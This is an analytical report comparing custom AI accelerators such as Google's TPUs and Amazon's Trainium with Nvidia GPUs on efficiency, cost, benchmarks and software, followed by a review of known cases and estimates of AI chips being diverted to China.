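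The TPU's grid of 256 by 256 cells reads each input from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications. Multiplying a list of 256 inputs by a full table of weights takes 65,536 multiplications, for which the grid reads 256 inputs and writes 256 results. A processor that read the input, the weight and the running total from memory for every multiplication, then wrote the total back, would need about 262,000 memory accesses. GPUs need fewer than that because they keep recent numbers in small local stores, but their matrix units are smaller than the TPU's grid and reuse each number fewer times. The grid also has to load its 65,536 weights, so the TPU runs many inputs through the same weights before changing them.

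The first TPU also had very little control logic. It had no caches and no circuits for guessing which instruction would come next or for reordering instructions, all of which take up a lot of space on ordinary processors. Its host server sent it about a dozen kinds of instruction, and a single 12-byte instruction could multiply 200 lists of inputs by the weights in the array, a total of 13 million multiplications. Control circuits took up 2% of the chip, compared with 30% for arithmetic and 37% for data buffers.

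Low-precision arithmetic saved further energy and chip area. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplication takes about a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication, and that an 8-bit integer addition takes a thirteenth of the energy and a thirty-eighth of the area of a 16-bit floating-point addition.

A large grid saves energy only when the data fill it. Ironwood's arrays take data in blocks 256 numbers wide, and the software pads anything narrower with zeros, which occupy multipliers without contributing to the answer. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) gives the example of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. Its attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones, works on pieces 128 numbers wide, so at most half of the array can do useful work. For a model with pieces 64 wide, such as OpenAI's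 gpt-oss, the limit is a quarter. GPUs multiply in smaller tiles, so they lose very little on such models.

### Measurements per watt, from the first TPU to Ironwood

Google started the TPU project because its engineers calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to recognise the speech on ordinary processors. They set out to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and had it running in data centres 15 months later.

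Jouppi and colleagues compared Google's TPU with an Nvidia K80 GPU and an Intel server processor from the same data centres, using six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference demand. Weighting each network by how much Google used it, they found one TPU was about 15 times as fast as one K80 die. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server. Without the host processors' power, the figure was 25 to 29 times, which Google gave as its justification for building the chip. The company would not publish its hardware costs, so its engineers used performance per watt in place of performance per dollar.

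These ratios are a poor guide to today's chips. The K80 lacked fast 8-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia has since added to its GPUs along with matrix units. Google's response-time limits also held the K80 back. On one network, 99% of answers had to arrive within about 7 milliseconds, and under that limit the K80 reached only 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80%. The TPU, however, drew 88% of its full power at 10% load in a test on another network, because the short schedule had left no time to add energy-saving features.

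On paper, the best custom accelerators still deliver more performance per watt, but their lead is much smaller. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Google's Ironwood at about 600 watts and 4,614 teraflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or 7.7 teraflops per watt. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of roughly 5,000 teraflops. If it draws 1,000 watts, the typical figure for a current AI chip in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), it delivers about 5 teraflops per watt. Amazon's Trainium2, at about 500 watts and 1,299 teraflops, delivers only 2.6, so specialisation does not guarantee efficiency. Amazon designed Trainium2 to be cheap. The wattages are approximate, and Google's may not cover the same parts as Nvidia's.

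Rated power is also a poor guide to what a chip draws in use. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Meta, measured eight kinds of AI hardware: the TPU v5e, Intel's Gaudi, chips from the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, two Nvidia GPUs and one from AMD. During decode, when memory is the bottleneck, the Nvidia GPUs drew 45% to 60% of their rated power, while the Cerebras, SambaNova and AMD chips drew 75% to 100%. Dividing speed by rated watts therefore understates the efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs on this kind of work.

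The same study found that the best chip depended on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of requests processed at once. When idle, Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi hardware used 10% to 60% more power than the GPUs, so an owner who cannot keep them busy loses much of the promised saving.

Golden and colleagues could measure the TPU's speed but not its power use, because Google's tools for cloud customers gave no power reading. The evidence that TPUs do more per watt than GPUs therefore still comes largely from specifications and from Google. According to Futurum's *Google Debuts Ironwood TPU to Drive Inference-Focused AI Architecture at Scale*, Google claims that Ironwood has twice the performance per watt of Trillium, the previous TPU, and nearly 30 times that of the second-generation TPU, but neither figure compares a TPU with a GPU.

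### Manufacturing cost and the designer's margin

The case on cost is stronger. The table compares what three chips cost to make, what a cloud company pays for them and how much peak speed it gets. The estimates are Epoch AI's, except for the cost of Trainium2, which Epoch takes from SemiAnalysis.

| Chip | Cost to make | What the cloud company pays | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Cost to make per H100-equivalent | Payment per H100-equivalent |
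|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | $4,600–5,500 | About $12,000 | 2.33 | About $2,200 | About $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | No separate estimate | About $4,000 | 0.67 | – | About $6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $5,700–7,300 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | About $2,600 | $13,000–17,000 |

Per unit of peak speed, the B200 costs perhaps a fifth more to make than Ironwood but two and a half to three times as much to buy. Nearly all of the difference in price comes from the suppliers' margins. Broadcom's margin on Ironwood is about 60%, or roughly $7,000 a chip. Nvidia's margin on the B200, which costs $6,400 to make, is 75% to 80%, or between $19,000 and $26,000 a chip.

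The real gap is somewhat smaller than the table shows. The $33,000 to $42,000 price is for a B200 in Nvidia's GB200 system, which has one Nvidia CPU for every two GPUs, and may include other parts of the server. Epoch's calculation from manufacturing cost gives $25,000 to $32,000 for the GPU alone. The Ironwood price covers only the chip module. Nvidia's margin also pays for chip design and software, while Google pays its own TPU architects and programmers on top of the $12,000.

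Amazon has cut out more of the margin than Google, because it does more of the design itself. An outside customer who buys TPUs pays Google's margin as well as Broadcom's. A Morgan Stanley analyst put Google's gross margin on TPU sales at 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. At that margin, a module that cost Google $12,000 would sell for about $17,000, still well below the price of a B200.

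Differences in chip price shrink when the comparison includes the cost of a complete system and its real output. SemiAnalysis estimated that a Trainium3 costs $20,000 to $25,000 up front and a GB200 about $53,000, according to Bloomberg, as relayed in World Journal's *亞馬遜挑戰Nvidia 要搶AI晶片生意 規模上看千億美元*. Once running costs and usable computing power were included, Trainium3's cost advantage fell to about 14%. Most of the drop is probably due to speed, because a Trainium3 has about half the peak speed of a B200. At the middle of its price range, it costs only about 16% less per unit of peak speed.

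### Cost per unit of output

A simple formula combines these factors. If P is the purchase price, H the number of hours the chip stays in service, w its power in kilowatts, e the price of a kilowatt-hour and q the useful output per hour, then

cost per unit of output = (P / H + w × e) / q

Over four years, or 35,040 hours, a chip that draws 1 kilowatt would use about $2,800 of electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. If the chip cost $37,500, the middle of Epoch's range for the GB200, the purchase price would come to $1.07 an hour and the electricity to $0.08, for a total of $1.15. If it produced 30 million tokens an hour, each million tokens would cost about 3.8 cents.

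The purchase price makes up most of this sum. Halving it would cut the cost by 47%, while halving the power use would cut the cost by 3.5%. A chip that is idle half the time produces half as many tokens at nearly the same total cost, so each token costs almost twice as much. Hardware that is cheap to buy can therefore be expensive to use if it is hard to keep busy.

The formula leaves out servers, network equipment, buildings, cooling and financing. SemiAnalysis includes these in its estimates of what a very large buyer pays per hour to own each chip. For July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.03 for Ironwood, $1.47 for OpenAI's Jalapeño, $1.86 for the GB200 and $2.31 for the GB300. By the formula, Ironwood's chip and electricity cost about $0.39 an hour, a third of the GB200's $1.15. The other costs add $0.64 for Ironwood and $0.71 for the GB200. Because these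 amounts are almost equal, Ironwood's total hourly cost is a little over half of the GB200's, rather than a third.

### Power as a limit on the size of a site

Electricity is a small part of the total cost even for a whole data centre. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, or about $26 billion per gigawatt, according to the IEEE ComSoc article. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, running a gigawatt of these systems constantly for four years would use $2.8 billion of electricity, about a ninth of their purchase price.

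Companies still treat performance per watt as a main goal because a site can only draw as much power as its grid connection and generators supply. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists power among the first things to optimise, since it affects both a system's total cost and how much hardware a data centre can hold. Kumari makes the same point about services, which can handle more requests within the existing power supply if they produce more tokens per unit of energy.

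At the wattages above, a site with 100 megawatts for its chips alone could run about 167,000 Ironwoods, equal in peak speed to 390,000 H100s. The same power would run 100,000 B200s, equal to 250,000 H100s, or 200,000 Trainium2s, equal to only about 134,000. A site with 100 megawatts in total would hold fewer chips, because servers, network equipment and cooling also need power. A company that cannot get a larger grid connection for two years would value Ironwood's extra output far more than the saving on its electricity bill.

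The three fleets in this example draw the same power but differ almost threefold in computing capacity, so an official who estimates a data centre's capacity from its electricity supply needs to know which chips it contains.

### Independent benchmarks

There was no good outside comparison of Google's newest TPU, Ironwood, with Nvidia's GPUs until September 2026, when Ibarra and colleagues published Ironwood's first results on InferenceX, an open benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. InferenceX measures how many tokens a chip produces when running open-weight models, and converts the result into dollars using SemiAnalysis's own hourly cost estimates.

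A chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, so the benchmark produces a curve instead of a single score. The Ironwood test ran Qwen3.5 397B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in 8-bit arithmetic. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The same chips did both prefill and decode, and none of the systems used speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them.

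| Result | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that high-volume setting | 5.41 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 2.40 seconds |

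At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood was about 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. In the high-volume setting, where it did best, it produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but users waited longer for an answer to begin. Over most of the curve, the Nvidia chips produced more tokens per chip, but Ironwood was cheaper. The B200 was cheaper at a median response time of around 30 seconds.

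Two other comparisons favoured Nvidia. Its GPUs keep their lead when they run the model in 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood's hardware does not support, though the quality of answers drops somewhat. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, can also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. At medium response times, this setup produced about 30% more output per dollar than Ironwood did without the split. Google splits the work this way for its own services, but the software it offers outsiders did not yet do so efficiently. Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close.

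SemiAnalysis measured the token output, but the dollar figures depend on a cost model. The 50% advantage over the B200 assumes that an outside buyer pays about $1.21 an hour for an Ironwood. At Google's own estimated cost of $1.03, the advantage grows to 77%. In the 100-token setting, the lead would disappear if the true hourly cost were 23% above the estimate. Google's engineers had also spent hundreds of hours tuning the TPU software for the one AI model tested. SemiAnalysis has since extended its Ironwood tests to agentic work with four models.

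Evidence on Trainium is thinner. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that SemiAnalysis found Trainium3 cheaper per token than the GB300 in some inference tasks. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* reports that AWS showed InferenceX results in its December 2026 keynote, but companies choose what to show in their keynotes. Results from MLPerf, the industry's older set of shared benchmarks, are also selective, because chipmakers follow common rules but decide which chips and tests to enter.

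### Makers' own claims

The makers' figures are mostly larger than the independent ones, and many do not compare a custom accelerator with a GPU. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors in September 2026 that Google offers 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference, but he did not name the product he was comparing against. Amazon claims that Trainium3 has up to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2, and that Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. Microsoft claims 30% better performance per dollar for its Maia 200. OpenAI and Broadcom reported better performance per watt in early tests of Jalapeño.

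*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports Amazon's claims of 30% to 40% better price-performance for Trainium servers than for comparable GPU servers, and about 54% lower cost per token on Amazon's own large language models. The first figure depends on rental prices, which AWS sets for both kinds of server. AWS could produce a 30% advantage by charging less for Trainium or more for GPUs, whatever the chips cost it. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the hardware, although customers care only about the rental price.

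### Design costs and the volume needed to recover them

Custom chips save money only if their owner uses enough of them. Design, testing, software and staff cost about the same whether the factory makes 10,000 chips or a million. If F is the fixed cost of a chip generation and s is the saving on each chip, the owner breaks even after F / s chips. Cloud companies do not publish F. If F were $1 billion and s were $10,000, a cautious figure given the prices above, the owner would break even after 100,000 chips.

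A cost of $1 billion comes to about $425 a chip when spread over the 2.35 million TPUs that Epoch estimates Google received in the first ten months of 2025, but $50,000 a chip, more than the price of a GB200, when spread over 20,000. Companies also bear the cost again with each new design. Meta plans a new MTIA generation roughly every six months, which leaves little time for each one to recover its cost. Kumari writes that manufacturing yields, memory supply and the expense of building compatible data-centre systems can also cancel the saving.

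Software for a custom chip can cost more than the chip itself. Amazon has agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and staff of Decart, an Israeli AI startup, partly to make Amazon's chips work better with customers' code. That is about $5,400 for each of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon had received by February 2026, more than the estimated $4,000 it paid per chip. Amazon will spread the price over many later chips, but a company with a smaller programme could not.

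### CUDA and the cost of switching

Most AI developers write in PyTorch, an open-source framework, rather than programming chips directly. PyTorch runs the heavy calculations through kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a particular chip. Developers write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and researchers have published many of them over the years. A company that moves to another chip cannot use these kernels and has to replace the ones it needs.

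Golden and colleagues identified software as a main bottleneck for every accelerator they tested. Translating a model into instructions for the chip took up to 5,000 times as long as on a GPU. Among the non-GPU accelerators, the TPU and Gaudi had the most mature software.

Software can greatly affect cost even between two GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* tested the Chinese model GLM 5.3 on agent tasks and found Nvidia's chips up to five times cheaper per token than AMD's at 150 tokens a second per user. It calculated that AMD would cost more per token even if its chips were free. The operator would still have to pay for electricity, servers and buildings, and with poor software the chips would produce too few tokens to make up for those costs.

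Amazon's customers had the same problem with Trainium. One software company could not get its models to run on Trainium even with help from Amazon's engineers and stayed with Nvidia, an unnamed executive told Bloomberg, according to World Journal. Anthropic, Trainium's largest outside user, needed dozens of its own engineers, working with Amazon's, to get a large number of the chips running smoothly. Globes' *הישראלי הבכיר באמזון על הקושי להתחרות באנבידיה*, an account of the same interviews, adds that many others who tried Trainium returned to Nvidia. It also reports that Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna Labs, admitted that Amazon's engineers had reached a dead end with the software. SemiAnalysis had noted that Trainium3 would launch without the programming mode most researchers prefer, and that Amazon did not plan to support it until mid-2026.

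A company like Anthropic can justify the effort of switching. If dozens of engineers cost $50 million a year and save 14% on a $5 billion computing bill, the company gains a net $650 million. A firm that spends $10 million a year on computing would save $1.4 million, enough to pay for only a few engineers. Switching therefore makes sense first for the largest users, and most of the Trainium chips in Amazon's data centres serve Anthropic, OpenAI, a few other large customers and Amazon itself.

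Both Amazon and Google are trying to make switching easier. In October 2026 Amazon released TorchNeuron, which it says runs PyTorch code on Trainium after a single configuration change and no rewriting (Reuters, *Amazon Says Its AI Chips Will Work With Popular Coding Language*, 2026). *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the tool is in public beta and that Amazon is making it open source. A second Amazon tool gives expert customers close control of calculation and memory. Amazon's engineers built both with the help of AI coding agents, which had become good at writing instructions for chips. If such agents keep improving, CUDA will protect Nvidia less than it has until now.

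Google's equivalent, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat the TPU as a native device. An older Google tool translated PyTorch into a different framework, JAX, and the extra layer caused many problems. Ibarra and colleagues write that even with TorchTPU, high performance will require kernels made for the TPU. They estimate that tuning a model takes weeks if its dimensions suit the TPU's arrays, while a model that does not fit needs new kernels before it can even match a GPU. Google's own engineers wrote in 2026 that teams no longer have months to optimise each new family of models, and described reusable components meant to avoid that work. Converted programs need tuning because a slow one can cancel all the savings from the cheaper chip.

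### Nvidia's gains per generation

A custom accelerator has to compete with the GPUs on sale when it reaches the data centre, which are usually newer than the ones its designers had in mind. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. The B200 of 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020.

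Performance estimates for Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, vary widely. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, tested early engineering samples on DeepSeek R1 and found 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar of the GB200. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300, a later and better chip than the GB200, on recorded coding-agent sessions. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result when Nvidia announced it, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*. AWS, which rents out the machines, advertises 2.5 times the inference performance and nearly twice the training performance of its GB300 servers.

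Even the lowest of these figures would remove much of Ironwood's advantage. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a Vera Rubin GPU at $3.61 an hour, 56% more than a GB300. If each GPU produced 2.5 times as many tokens, each token would cost about 37% less. That is slightly more than the 34% by which Ironwood undercut the B300 at 100 tokens a second. Google is also improving its chips, and its TPU 8i supports 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacked. A cloud company that designs its own chips commits itself to matching Nvidia's improvements every year or two, and one weak generation could leave it with hardware that costs more to use than the GPUs it was meant to replace.

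### Bargaining power and security of supply

A company that designs its own chip can save money on the GPUs it still buys. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) argue in *TPUv7* that the more TPUs an AI lab buys, the more it saves on its spending with Nvidia, because a customer with a credible alternative can negotiate a better price. Nvidia has room to lower its prices, since a B200 that costs $6,400 to make sells for $25,600 at a 75% margin and would sell for $16,000 at Broadcom's 60%. AWS still plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs, so every $1,000 off the price would save it $2 billion. Contract prices are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how large a discount, if any, Amazon has obtained by having Trainium. But the prospect of a discount explains why a company might keep funding a chip that is only slightly cheaper than Nvidia's.

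Cloud companies also want a supply of chips that Nvidia does not ration. According to Epoch AI, leaders of most major AI companies have said that they want more chips than they can get. Kumari lists control over supply and more predictable planning among the reasons for designing chips. Custom chips only partly solve the supply problem, because they need the same memory and factories as GPUs. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model business, told Bloomberg that the number of Trainium chips Amazon can sell depends mainly on how much capacity TSMC can provide.

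## Records of deployment and diversion: where the chips go

Until 2026 nearly every TPU and Trainium chip stayed in a data centre run by its designer. Google has begun selling its chips to other companies, and Amazon plans to follow. Nvidia has sold chips to outsiders for years, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The known smuggling cases involve Nvidia chips, but the lack of known TPU cases offers little reassurance because outsiders have only recently begun to own TPUs.

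### Used, rented or sold

The designer of a custom accelerator can use the chip for its own products, as Meta does with its MTIA chips. It can also rent out time on the chip, or sell it, in which case the chip goes to a building that somebody else controls.

Google's cloud division rents out both TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) named Kakao, Pfizer and Deutsche Börse among the customers driving demand for this infrastructure, but did not say which of them use TPUs. According to IEEE ComSoc, Google's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, told investors in September 2026 that Google also sells TPU systems directly to companies such as Anthropic, and sells TPUs through a cloud-computing joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. A cloud venture has its own customers, so the people using those TPUs may have no contract with Google.

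Anthropic seems to be moving from renting TPUs towards owning them. In October 2025 Pichai told investors that Anthropic planned to "access" up to 1 million TPUs, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. If all of them were Ironwoods, they would have the computing power of 2.3 million H100s, more than half of Google's TPU capacity at the end of 2025. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was the largest of Broadcom's six accelerator customers. Revenue from the six was about $12 billion between May and July, so Anthropic accounted for at least a sixth of that, or $2 billion. At the $12,000 that Google is thought to pay for an Ironwood, $2 billion would buy about 170,000 chips. The number would be lower if Anthropic paid for whole racks.

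### Google's and Amazon's sales

According to Toyo Keizai, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the first revenue from TPU systems, in the second quarter of 2026, was small and that most would come in 2027. Hardwareluxx's *Amazon plant Verkauf von KI-Chips* reported that Alphabet had signed a limited number of contracts for these systems. Alphabet counts the contracts in Google Cloud's $514 billion order backlog and has been building up stocks of hardware ahead of delivery.

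Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Alphabet's management named TPU system sales as one cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) reported that Pichai said a variety of customers wanted the systems. Alphabet includes these sales in its cloud revenue, so their size cannot be determined from the total.

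Morgan Stanley forecasts 3.2 gigawatts of TPU sales in 2027, more than ten times the 0.3 gigawatts it expects for the second half of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc. For 2028 it forecasts 4.2 gigawatts, worth $108 billion. If each TPU needed a kilowatt, including its share of the servers and network equipment, the 2027 sales would come to 3.2 million TPUs, between a third and two-thirds of the output that analysts forecast for that year. This estimate combines one bank's forecast with a guess about power, but it suggests that a large part of TPU production could soon go to data centres Google does not run.

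Amazon is about 18 months behind. In October its chief executive, Andy Jassy, confirmed the plan to sell Trainium from late 2027 and described it as a multibillion-dollar business, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The first products will be ready-to-use systems. Amazon's engineers are already testing Trainium in data centres that AWS did not build, and with different networking equipment. Jassy has also said that Amazon's chips would bring in about $50 billion a year if it sold them, but that figure treats AWS as a paying customer, so it is a poor guide to outside sales.

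### What a sale changes for tracking

Captive chips are hard to count, but a government can find them easily because a single company operates each one. The government can ask that company, which has a lot to lose by lying to regulators.

Sales records make sold chips easier to count, but the chips are harder to find later. The buyer may sell its old hardware when a new generation arrives, go bankrupt, move its servers abroad, or turn out to be a front for someone else. Google can forbid resale in its contracts, but those contracts bind only the companies that sign them.

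The first buyers of Google's chips pose a modest diversion risk, because there are few of them and Anthropic needs all the computing power it can get. The risk grows as Google and Amazon sell to smaller companies and little-known cloud firms. Selling complete systems instead of loose chips would not remove the risk, because the largest known smuggling case involved complete servers.

### How Nvidia chips reached China

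In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men over that case. One is a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a US company that builds servers around Nvidia GPUs, another managed sales at its Taiwan office, and the third was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme:

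1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers, supposedly for its own use. False documents persuaded the manufacturer's compliance staff that it was the end user.
2. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.
4. For inspections, the conspirators set out thousands of non-working replicas in the places where the servers were supposed to be. Surveillance cameras recorded two of them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

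The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a specific figure for diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million of servers went to China.

The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The Taiwan manager was still a fugitive, and the charges against him and the co-founder remain allegations.

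If the account is accurate, an inspector who checks stickers during a site visit cannot be sure where the chips are. This is one reason for the interest in having the chip itself prove its identity and location.

In a smaller case, a Houston-area businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in 2025 after exporting or trying to export $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company and traced more than $50 million of its funding to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Shipping papers described the chips as items such as "adapter modules". Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts only 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China, partly because investigators seized some of the goods.

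The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is at an earlier stage. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) stated in November that Commerce began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in that statement, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* pointed out.

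According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000. This gap is part of the reason Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of around 111,000 H100s. Chips can be missing from a survey for innocent reasons, such as storage or transit, and Epoch's range for the number that Megaspeed diverted starts at zero. But finding the gap required a seller that knew what its customer had bought and could visit the data centres. Google or Amazon would need to make the same checks on the systems they sell.

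Smugglers use many routes. US prosecutors have charged three other people over an alleged route through Thailand, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Jacobs reported in *Taiwan just busted an alleged Nvidia GPU smuggling ring* that Taiwanese investigators suspect at least one shipment went through Japan and Hong Kong. Some purchases are small. C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

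### Estimates of the smuggled total

Epoch AI estimated the total computing power smuggled in 2024 and 2025 in two ways. The first started from a dozen publicly alleged cases, which together come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted these for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up for undiscovered smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of the diverted computing power had come to light, with a range of roughly 10% to 80%. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

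The other method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that buyers brought in without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000. Combining the estimates from both methods gave a median of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At that median, smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power.

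The table compares Epoch's medians with earlier ones from CNAS, which covered 2024, and from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which added 2025.

| Period | Earlier estimate (chips) | Epoch AI (chips) | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
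| Both years | 378,000 (ChinaTalk) | 466,000 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took its range for sales per dealer from CNAS. That range matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is thin. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since a dealer can advertise chips it does not have.

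Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ for reasons other than smuggling, so the gap supports the other evidence but doesn't prove smuggling on its own.

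The lower bound of 290,000 is more reliable than the median because it is close to the total from public allegations, while the median depends on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

### TPUs and Trainium in the smuggling record

Epoch AI's list of cases names only Nvidia chip models. The closest thing to a TPU case involves designs rather than chips. US prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of taking more than 1,000 confidential files, believed to include detailed TPU specifications, while secretly working for two companies in China. He had pleaded not guilty as of January 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*.

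The lack of known TPU or Trainium diversion cases fits the idea that captive chips are hard to divert. Smugglers bought Nvidia chips through front companies, but nobody could buy a TPU that way while Google kept them all. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about the chips Google now sells. Prosecutors say the Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and they brought charges 29 months later, in March 2026. A TPU diversion from the first systems Google sold, in the second quarter of 2026, would become public in late 2028 if it took as long to surface.

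Even a longer period without reports of TPU smuggling would not rule it out. If each scheme had a one-in-four chance of becoming public, as Epoch assumes for Nvidia chips, the chance that five separate schemes all stayed hidden would be 0.75⁵, or about 24%. For ten schemes, it would be about 6%. The absence of reports would then be good evidence against dozens of schemes but not against a few. The chance of detection may be lower for TPUs, because investigators and journalists have mostly searched for Nvidia products.

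Smugglers may also have less reason to want TPUs, because Chinese developers depend on CUDA too. That protection will weaken if TorchTPU and TorchNeuron work as well as their makers hope.

### Remote rental

Chinese companies can use chips they do not possess by renting them in data centres abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on rented Nvidia chips and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) relayed. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Tom's Hardware reported that the engineers' company had earlier rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but that as Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the Malaysian data centre asked it to register a Malaysian company instead.

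A system that tracks chips would not flag this arrangement. The servers stay in the data centre named on their export papers, and a location check would confirm it. The only things transferred are the data sent in and the trained model sent out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimates in April 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally, subject to sanctions lists and limits on end use. Epoch therefore left rented computing out of its estimates, so China's total access to advanced chips is larger than they suggest. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice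 Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A Malaysian data centre with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers is due to open in 2027, and its operator expects to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts this kind of access.

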